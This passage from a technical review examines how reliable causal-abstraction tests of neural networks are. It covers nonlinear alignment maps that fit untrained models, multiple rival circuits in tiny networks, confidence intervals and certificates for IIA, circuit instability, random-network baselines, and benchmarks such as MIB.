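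The researchers repeated the experiment on the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their graph had one node, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. When the models had random weights, nonlinear maps reached 100 percent at every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 percent from the start of training. Linear maps' scores followed the model's performance much more closely.

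The graph for choosing the right name perfectly matches the untrained model, which can't choose it, only when swaps are made. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model still gives its wrong answers. The formal definition of causal abstraction requires a match in that case too, so the graph is not an abstraction of the untrained model, and comparing their outputs without swaps would be enough to rule it out. The result is a warning about relying on IIA alone.

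For one same-different algorithm, whose only middle node stores the first object, IIA stayed around 50 percent even with nonlinear maps. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps fitted more than 99 percent of them, but with 1,280,000 swaps, it couldn't exceed 55 percent even on the training data. The most likely explanation is that the reversible network was too small to represent such a complicated function.

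Distances between activations suggest why the function has to be so complicated. The researchers measured the distance between the closest pairs of inputs that gave the same two verdicts, and between the closest pairs that didn't. In the original inputs, the second distance was about twice the first. By the third layer, it was about 45 times as large. The network had pushed together inputs that differed only in ways irrelevant to the task, and a map that recovers the first object has to separate them again. So failing to fit a graph can reveal something about a network even when a perfect map exists in principle.

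### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that a computer could list and test every candidate explanation. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

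The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A search found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 readings altogether.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for its nodes in the network. They tried two algorithms on the same network, and both passed with an IIA of 100 percent. They found a total of 159 different perfect alignments for the two algorithms.

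In a second XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas that compute XOR within a certain depth, and four of them had perfect alignments. The intervention test was useful because it ruled out 52 formulas that always give the right output, but it couldn't distinguish between the other four.

The much larger number of gate readings partly reflects a weaker test. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from the second network. In some of them, a neuron computes OR of its two incoming values, and in others it copies the first value. The two gates differ only when the first value is 0 and the second is 1. But in these readings, the first value is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Whenever the second value is 1, the first is too, so the two gates always give the same output.

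If we count readings as different only when they assign different values to some neuron on a real input, the 24 reduce to six. These six differ in the threshold between 0 and 1 for neurons with three levels of activation. An interchange intervention could produce the missing combination by taking the two incoming values from different inputs, but the search for gate readings didn't include interventions. The figure of 45,543 is therefore a poor measure of how many explanations would pass stricter tests.

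As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the trend was no longer clear beyond four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, so it may have fewer rival explanations than its size suggests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very unlike language models, but think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in larger models should show why.

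A street map and a railway map of the same city can both be accurate. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations of a network can likewise coexist if they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. They tried to exclude such cases by fixing both the behavior to explain and the method of simplifying it. Their rival explanations conflict over which intermediate values the network computes, or where it computes them.

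### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a network has two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It copies $X_1$ to a middle neuron, $X_3$, then copies $X_3$ to the output, ignoring $X_2$. The two inputs are equal in all the available data, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

We can build a graph with three nodes in a row, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, and match $Y_1$ to $X_2$, $Y_2$ to $X_3$, and $Y_3$ to the output. The graph predicts the output correctly on both inputs, and setting $Y_2$ to 0 or 1 gives the same result as setting $X_3$ to that value. So the graph passes every test, even though its first arrow starts from an input that the network ignores. The mistake shows only on an input like (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the graph outputs 0.

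Language contains many such pairs. In "this dog" and "these dogs", both words show whether the subject is singular or plural. A model choosing between "is" and "are" might use either word, and swaps between ordinary sentences of this kind can't show which one it uses. The ungrammatical "these dog" would, because its two words disagree in number.

If we restrict the graph to cases where $X_1 = X_2$, all its predictions are true. That may be enough for someone who only wants to describe typical behavior. But the arrow is still wrong, so someone who wants to know which input the network uses still gets the wrong answer.

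Adding more test inputs does not permanently solve the problem either, because for any finite set of inputs, we could build another network that uses the same mechanism on all of them and a different one on the next input. Any claim about untested inputs therefore depends on an assumption about the network, such as that it has no special rule for them.

The earlier tests of the hand-built network used only activations that real inputs produce, because other values gave meaningless results. A researcher can't keep to that safeguard when two quantities always agree in real data, because finding out which one matters requires separating them artificially. The result could then come from a pathway that the network never normally uses.

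### Restricting the map

The theorem shows that a test allowing every reversible map cannot reject any algorithm that solves the task. Researchers can allow only linear maps instead, but they may then miss variables that the network stores in another form. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this choice.

The best evidence for staying with linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers chose. The task was to evaluate "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes the two bracketed parts and then checks whether either is true. The other computes "$a$ or $c$" and then checks whether that and $b$ are both true. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to use the second algorithm.

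They then searched that layer of each network for both algorithms. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored 100 percent in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75 percent in the first and 65 percent in the second. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm scored almost as high as the correct one in the first network and reached 100 percent in the second. Here the test could identify the correct algorithm only when the maps were restricted to linear ones.

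However, the researchers had trained these networks to keep each node in its own set of neurons, so a linear map was bound to work. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that separation. Linear maps can also create spurious features, as the false carry graphs showed. And more than one explanation can still fit when maps must be linear, because Méloux and colleagues found their many alignments by assigning nodes to individual neurons, even without a rotation.

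Another proposal is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. The penalty would be heavy for the map in the theorem's proof, which has to contain the graph's answer to every swap and so does the computation that the graph attributes to the network. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, makes a similar objection to the philosophers' thought experiments about rocks and other objects, arguing that they fail as a matter of computational complexity.

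The Pythia experiments suggest that the complexity of the map is informative. Early in training, only the largest nonlinear maps gave perfect scores on the 410-million-parameter model. Later, maps with one or two layers were enough, as we would expect if the model was learning to represent the order of the names in a more accessible form.

But nobody knows how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex alignment map. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to work out the property for itself, so its success may reveal little about the network. Researchers suggested measuring how long a description the probe needs, or reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, but they never agreed on a solution. Reporting scores for alignment maps at several levels of complexity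 at least shows whether a favored graph passes with simpler maps than its rivals do, which a single score from a flexible map can't show.

### Random weights and unfamiliar names

Repeating the search on a network with random weights can quickly expose an uninformative score. If an untrained Pythia model scores 100 percent, the same score from a trained model is no evidence that it learned the algorithm.

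Random networks are not a neutral baseline, though. With nonlinear maps, the fully trained Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained versions. The researchers suspect that late in training, these small models' activations varied mostly in a few directions, which made information about the input harder to extract. A graph could therefore describe part of a trained network correctly and still score no higher than the random baseline.

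Beating a baseline also doesn't establish that a graph is right. In the task with three pairs, the researchers chose swaps that changed the correct answer half the time, so coordinates with no influence would score 50 percent. The wrong algorithm scored 75 percent, probably because it solves the same task as the correct one and the two often agree after a swap. Comparing it with the correct algorithm was much more informative.

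Testing on unfamiliar inputs gave the clearest improvement. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map that worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still scored 100 percent and a linear one did reasonably well. The untrained model's earlier perfect score apparently depended on names used to train the map.

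This test catches maps that have merely memorized their training data, because a lookup table has no entry for a new name. It doesn't catch every false graph. In the task with three pairs, each object was a new list of random numbers, so the test objects were always new, but the wrong algorithm still scored nearly 100 percent with nonlinear maps. Those maps had learned something that worked on new objects, but it wasn't the algorithm the researchers had trained the network to use. The test also doesn't solve the problem of $X_1$ and $X_2$ when the test inputs resemble the training inputs, since the two are still equal in every new example.

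### Implementation without much explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently. They are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is contrived, but they say that not every such claim explains much.

Geiger, Harding and Icard start from the view that a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and answers questions about what would happen if things were different. On this view, even a contrived map qualifies for every question that can be posed in terms of the graph. Researchers can use the map to find which operation on the network corresponds to changing a node, and they can change one node without disturbing the others. Rejecting the map would require a further principle, such as a theory of which properties are natural or of what a network's internal states represent. They even suggest reading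 the proof as a method for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that people who insist a network doesn't "really" use an algorithm are expressing a view about what makes an explanation good. For a fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one time, they find it hard to see what more anyone could ask of a causal explanation. But people nearly always want to know about other cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with those.

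Geiger, Harding and Icard also report that even reversible neural networks could not learn the maps required for the algorithm that stores the first object. In the task with three pairs, however, nonlinear maps easily fitted the wrong algorithm, so contrived maps are sometimes easy to find in practice.

Being able to control a network's output seems to be weaker evidence for a graph than it first appears. In the example with 16 inputs, a researcher can make the network give the graph's answer after any swap, but only by using a table that already contains that answer. The same method would work for a graph with a different middle node. The researcher does control the output, but this gives no reason to think that one graph describes the network's own computation better than the other.

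Still, it is coherent to separate implementation from explanation. If any reversible map is allowed, "this network implements this algorithm" adds almost nothing to the facts that the network solves the task, is large enough and keeps its inputs distinct. The claim becomes informative when it specifies the allowed maps, because it can then be false. One such claim about the small network trained on the same-different task is that some rotation of the first layer reveals a node for the first object. The searches found an IIA of about 50 percent for this claim.

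## How reliable are the test results themselves?

Researchers measure IIA on a sample of input pairs but use it to support a claim about all the pairs they could have tested, so a score of 90 percent is an estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers nevertheless tend to report IIA as a single number without a margin of error.

### Ninety percent on 100 pairs

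Suppose that a graph and a network agree after 90 of 100 swaps, on pairs drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true average. With 95 percent confidence, the error here is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{200}} \approx 0.136$$

The true IIA could therefore be anywhere from 76 to 100 percent. Since each swap either succeeds or fails, we can also use the exact binomial interval, which is narrower, at about 82 to 95 percent. To get within two points by Hoeffding's inequality, a researcher would need about 4,600 pairs.

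Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent. A hundred pairs made from ten sentences contain much less information than a hundred made from 200 different sentences. The intervals also assume that the researcher chose the alignment map before seeing these pairs. If the researcher tries 20 maps on the same 100 pairs and reports the best one, its score will tend to be too high. The researcher can either test that map on new pairs or allow each of the 20 maps only a twentieth of the 5 percent risk of error, which widens every interval.

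### Stopping early and hunting for failures

Researchers often check a score while the test is running and stop when it looks good enough. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, so the total risk grows beyond 5 percent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that remain valid however often a researcher checks. These methods certify the average score over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. A typical certificate would be that IIA is at least 90 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

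The simplest method divides the 5 percent risk among all possible sample sizes. The interval after $n$ pairs gets a risk of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{n^2}$$

which is 3.0 percent for the first pair, 0.76 percent for the second, and so on. These risks add up to 5 percent even if the test never ends. The chance that any of the intervals misses is therefore at most 5 percent, and the researcher can stop at any point for any reason. The price is a wider interval. After 100 pairs the margin is 26 points instead of 14, so a score of 90 percent would guarantee only 64.

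A second method works like a betting game. The researcher imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each swap at odds that would be fair if the true IIA were, say, 85 percent. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most one in twenty, so if the gambler gets that far, the researcher can rule out 85 percent. The researcher can test every other value the same way. This method needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. In one of Asiaee's experiments, it took 64 runs to certify a fidelity of 90 percent, while the simpler method took 1,141.

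Researchers may also want to test more of the swaps that look likely to fail. Suppose one kind of swap makes up 10 percent of the stated distribution and fails half the time, while all other swaps succeed. The true failure rate is 5 percent. If the researcher devotes 30 percent of the tests to that kind and draws the rest from the stated distribution, that kind makes up 37 percent of the tests and the observed failure rate rises to 18.5 percent. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the swap's frequency in the stated distribution divided by its frequency in the tests. Each failure then counts as $0.10/0.37 = 0.27$ of a failure, and the expected rate is 5 percent again.

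The guarantee holds only if the researcher sets the sampling rule for each swap before seeing its result, and if some fixed share of the swaps still come from the stated distribution. Without that share, a single result could get an enormous weight. The researcher may choose which nodes to swap and which source input to use, but must draw base inputs at random. In Asiaee's own comparison, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more runs than random sampling. It took a median of 118 runs to show that a poor abstraction was below 70 percent, compared with 88 for random sampling, and 3,800 to certify a borderline case at 90 percent, compared with 1,217.

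A certificate also depends heavily on the stated distribution. Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 neurons to 256 and tested whether the smaller network still matched the original. The two agreed 99 percent of the time when each remaining neuron had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent of the time when that chance was 50 percent. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the first would think much better of the smaller network.

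A certificate also cannot show that the score measures the right thing. Asiaee certified several circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by copying their heads' activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. Three name mover heads recovered 96 percent of the original behavior, and thirteen heads recovered 97 percent. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads, so even a certified high score here is weak evidence of which heads belong in the circuit. The false graph in which a carry adds seven could also have received a certificate. Asiaee states that the method addresses how well data estimate a quantity and leaves open whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

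### How much a discovered circuit changes

Certificates apply to a circuit that has already been found. The search for that circuit also relied on a sample, and a different sample might have led to a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the circuit changes with the sample, using edge attribution patching and its variants.

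The exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varied from input to input, with a standard deviation often about half the average effect. Edge attribution patching, which only estimates these effects, gave scores whose standard deviation often exceeded their average.

If an edge's effect varies across inputs by half its average, the mean over 100 inputs is typically accurate to about 5 percent. Because a search keeps the edges above some cutoff, even errors this small can change which edges are included if many edges lie close to it.

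Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to test how much whole circuits vary with the data. They built each new dataset by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and then ran the search again. After 100 rounds, they compared every pair of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges.

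| Task | Model | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
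| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8, and only one of these eight cases qualifies. Low overlap is less worrying in some of the other cases, because the last column shows that their circuits match the model poorly. If a circuit disagrees with the model on two thirds of inputs, it has already failed, and it hardly matters that another search finds a different failed circuit. The greater-than results are the most troubling, because those circuits matched the Llama models on about four fifths of inputs but overlapped little with each other.

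Circuits were more stable when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than under bootstrapping. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism survives such changes. But the result is strange, because new data should vary at least as much as resamples of old data. The circuits for the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on only 15 percent of inputs in the new datasets, compared with 66 percent under bootstrapping, so the runs probably differed in some other way.

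Changing the settings of the search had even larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the model on 19 and 20 percent of inputs, so this measure gives no reason to prefer either.

For the same task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits found with varying settings. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Only four appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits, according to the paper's list of frequencies, though a caption gives seven. The searches all left out the same edges, nearly 99 percent of the total, but were much less consistent in which of the remaining edges they included.

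The network may still have a single best circuit. Some of the instability could come from small samples and poor estimates, which better methods could reduce. Méloux and colleagues also count all edges equally, so changes in unimportant edges could obscure a stable core of important ones.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a thousand tests produce about 50 false positives when there is no real effect.

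*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose authors include Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, uses the name for any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The untrained Pythia models with a perfect IIA are one example. The authors recommend running the whole analysis, including any search, on a set of null networks that lack the mechanism. If $k$ of $B$ null networks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

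$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

For instance, if two of 100 random networks match the real network's score, $p$ is $3/101$, or about 3 percent. Twenty random networks are enough to bring $p$ below 5 percent if none of them matches that score.

The paper tried this on probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes were far more accurate than guessing on the activations of any layer of BERT, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random counterparts. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the words themselves (for example, "the" is easy to identify as an article) and is still present after passing through random layers.

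In a third experiment, probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The control network had randomized layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to 38 percent after the random layers, while the last trained layers did clearly better than their random counterparts. A fully random network would not have isolated what the layers contribute, because its embeddings would be random too.

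Researchers can also use a partly trained network as the null network, to check whether a mechanism appears only late in training, and can shuffle the labels to measure how well a probe does by chance. Some of these controls take no more compute than a single run of the model, so limited compute is rarely a good reason to omit them.

A finding that beats random networks has passed only what the paper calls "a low bar". A rival graph for the same task may beat them just as easily.

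### What an average can hide

Even a precisely measured average success rate may not describe any input well. Suppose a graph describes the network correctly on 95 percent of inputs and is useless on the other 5 percent, and a swap fails whenever either of its two inputs is one of those. Then about 90 percent of swaps ($0.95^2$) succeed. Occasional random failures on every kind of input could produce the same average.

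*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early way to tell these cases apart. It treats each input as a point and connects two points if swaps between them work in both directions. The largest group in which every point is connected to every other is a region where the causal graph makes no mistakes. One failed swap is enough to keep two inputs out of the same group, so Li and colleagues, who used this approach to find the missing node in the logic task, require only about 98 percent of the pairs in a region to be connected. They also train a classifier to predict which region a new input belongs to, so that the regions can't simply be lists of inputs that happened to work.

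They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. According to the proposed graph, the model works out the statement's position in the list and looks up the answer there. Only 24 percent of all pairs were connected, but the graph worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and its failures were mostly on those in between. On new prompts about those four positions, IIA was 90 percent. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by checking each position by hand, which is some evidence that the method finds real boundaries.

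A second case is much less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents a city's language. IIA was 14.3 percent overall but about 98 percent within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within a group of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. When two cities have the same language, the graph predicts that swapping it changes nothing. Coordinates with no influence would pass that test, so the high scores in these two regions are no evidence that the graph works anywhere. The region in the previous example contained four different positions, so the graph predicted that many swaps there would change the answer.

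Once researchers know which inputs a graph fails on, they can use another graph for those inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, assigns each input to one of several partial graphs, or to a trivial graph if none of them explains it. The trivial graph leaves the intermediate steps unspecified. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the partial graphs. A researcher can always gain accuracy by giving up strength, so it makes sense to report both.

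One test used GPT-2 small, trained to evaluate logical formulas with 64 possible inputs. When the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100 percent, no single graph covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of graphs covered 75 percent and another covered 88 percent. When the required IIA was only 80 percent, every candidate graph covered all the inputs, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between them.

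Combining graphs makes an explanation more flexible and therefore easier to overfit. The program used the swap results to assign inputs to graphs, and 64 inputs allow little independent checking. A combined graph is more believable if inputs are assigned by a simple rule, such as "the model adds the first two numbers when they are small," rather than by a list of 56 inputs.

### Networks with a known answer

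All these checks are indirect, because nobody knows the true graph of an ordinary trained network. Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks that follow a graph they choose. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, produced early examples. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on trained networks.

*InterpBench* (2024) uses models that are more like ordinary networks. It contains 85 small transformers trained by gradient descent, but their training objective also made swaps between components behave as they would in a Tracr program. One more model learned a simplified version of the circuit for identifying indirect objects.

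Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, combined a planted circuit of this kind with tests on real language models. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colors and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Its first part compares ways of finding circuits. For the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge of the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. The real models have no known circuit, so MIB instead measures how far circuits of various sizes are from a faithfulness score of 1:

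$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may use a share $k$ of the edges, and $f$ is its faithfulness score (lower is better). Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the following results for variants of edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small, indirect object | CMD, Qwen-2.5, indirect object |
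|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The best method does well in all three columns. But EAP with average values was second best at recovering the planted circuit and the worst of the four on the real models, while the method that was worst at recovering the planted circuit was among the best on the real models. This may partly be because MIB ablates with values from another input, which puts EAP with average values at a disadvantage. The planted column also comes from a single small model, so differences of a few hundredths may not be meaningful. Still, how well a method recovers a planted circuit clearly doesn't reliably predict its scores on the real models,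 or vice versa.

CMD reveals little about small circuits. It weights every value of $k$ equally, so circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges account for only a hundredth of the range. A method whose circuits were useless below that size and perfect above it would score about 0.01, as good as the best entry in the table. Many of the circuits that researchers hope to understand have less than 1 percent of the edges.

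Three teams submitted eight new methods for finding circuits to the shared task, a competition based on MIB. Averaging the scores of several methods worked well, as did dropping edges with inconsistent effects. The best new entries lowered CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02. Arad and colleagues list no planted-circuit scores for the new methods, so their table doesn't show whether these methods are better at finding a true circuit.

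One of the teams, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), found the instability that Méloux and colleagues describe. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, they ran a search on ten resamples of the indirect-object data in GPT-2 small, and 9.1 percent of the edges they considered switched between helping and hurting performance. On the indirect-object validation data, removing unstable edges improved CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2 but worsened it from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5. They also replaced the usual quick selection of edges with a program that finds the highest-scoring circuit of a given size. The circuits' total scores rose significantly but their faithfulness barely improved, which suggests that the weak point is the scores themselves.

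MIB's second part compares ways of finding the variables of a proposed graph. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best, and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. In the shared task, one team made significant gains with nonlinear maps. But people proposed these variables for real language models rather than planting them there, so a higher score means a better fit to the proposal, and nonlinear maps can fit proposals even in random networks. Some of the tests are also small. The private test set for questions about colors has 50 items, and with one swap per item, a score of 90 percent would leave the true value between about 78 and 97 percent.

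## What makes an accurate graph a good explanation?

A graph can pass every test described so far and still be a poor explanation. One example is the exact graph that connects the hand-built network's inputs directly to its output. Researchers also need a reason to choose one graph over others that fit equally well, and philosophers of science have long debated what counts as such a reason.

### What-if questions

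Woodward (1997) argued that an explanation has to show how an outcome would have changed under different conditions, as well as that the outcome was to be expected. A falling barometer gives people reason to expect a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm, so the barometer doesn't explain it. This idea grew into the interventionist account, which treats explanation as answering what-if questions. Geiger, Harding and Icard start from this account. They cite Woodward's later work and a 2010 paper by Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, who think that explanatory power has several dimensions. One explanation can therefore be better than another in some respects and worse in others.

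Two graphs of the hand-built network illustrate this. The first is the three-gate graph, and the second keeps the sizes of the differences within the pairs, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The network answers "no" when its output is positive, which happens when $|d_1-d_2| > 0.99\,(d_1+d_2)$. If $L$ is the larger difference and $S$ the smaller, this becomes

$$L - S > 0.99L + 0.99S, \quad\text{or}\quad S < \frac{L}{199}$$

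So according to the second graph, the network measures both differences and answers "no" if the smaller is less than 1/199 of the larger.

The two graphs always agree on inputs of zero and one. The size graph has a wider range because it is also right about every other number, and about the intervention that sets both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 5, which the three-gate graph got wrong. It is also more precise, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ are enough to calculate the exact output. The three-gate graph is simpler, because its nodes take only two values and it uses one rule three times.

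Which graph explains better depends on the question. Suppose someone asks why the network answers "no" to 1, 0, 1, 1 but "yes" to 1, 0, 0, 1. The three-gate graph explains this well, because the second pair no longer matches and the sizes would be a distraction. But the three-gate graph can't explain why the network answers "no" to 1, 0, 0.001, 0. Both pairs differ, so the graph predicts "yes".

Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation should contain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes. Carl Craver criticized a famous model of the nerve impulse because it includes channels in the cell membrane but omits the molecular machinery that opens them. On this view, more relevant detail makes a better explanation. Michael Strevens would instead remove every detail that makes no difference to the outcome being explained.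 For example, the exact path of a rock doesn't help explain why a window broke, but it does help explain why the window broke into those particular pieces.

Strevens adds that one shouldn't merge causes that work in very different ways, such as a rock and a sonic boom, even though either can break a window. This also seems sensible for graphs of neural networks. If one node covers two unrelated mechanisms, the graph may predict the result of every swap researchers have tried, but the mechanisms could respond differently to new conditions.

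### Predicting untested cases

A contrived map may count as implementation, but Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that it provides what people usually want from an explanation. People see a small sample of a network's behavior and want to know what it will do elsewhere, and perhaps how further training will change it. Most tasks are also only loosely defined. Nobody believes, for instance, that a benchmark for detecting toxic language covers everything the task involves.

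Their example is a child who can do the same-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the three-gate graph describes the child's method, and the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, then the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the same gate can compare them. If the child fails, that gate did not represent sameness in general.

A graph of a neural network supports this kind of prediction only if the network processes unfamiliar inputs through the same variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this is unlikely when the variables have little to do with how the network works. This is a reason to prefer simple maps, such as rotations, even if other maps also count as implementation. They expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task.

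In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues, who include Icard, tested whether a graph helps to predict a language model's performance on unfamiliar inputs. They took graphs that earlier researchers had proposed for five tasks and used DAS to find the variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on familiar prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits, and they replaced the dollar sign with another currency's. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, predicts whether the model has answered a new prompt correctly:

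1. Run the model on the new prompt, recording its answer and the activations that encode the graph's variable.
2. Insert those activations into runs on several familiar prompts.
3. Check how often the model then gives the answer that the graph predicts for the inserted value.
4. Treat a high success rate as a sign that the answer to the new prompt was correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other uses probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, based on activations chosen without the graph. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each column shows the best version of its method.

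| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits | Another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing between two names | Another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts | Another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Recalling facts | Different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
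| Exam questions | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction | Rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score across all ten was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage appeared mainly on unfamiliar prompts. With prices in dollars, the best probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe lost most of its predictive value, while counterfactual simulation lost little.

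Locating the variable was not enough by itself. A probe trained on the price variable scored only 0.69 after the currency changed. Another method, which measures how clearly the activations encode one of the variable's possible values, scored 0.69 on facts in another language, far lower than the model's own confidence scored. The main comparison omits counterfactual simulation with a false graph, which would show how much of the success depends on having the right graph. For exam questions, the graph covers little more than the multiple-choice format, and on familiar questions the model's confidence predicted correctness as well as any method.

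Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers had near-perfect IIA but predicted correctness poorly. They suspect the model computes these variables easily whether its final answer is right or wrong. For example, a model might always register the upper price limit correctly and make its mistakes later. A node for that limit would be accurate but wouldn't help predict those mistakes. They suggest that when two locations for a variable have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

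### When a slightly wrong graph may be better

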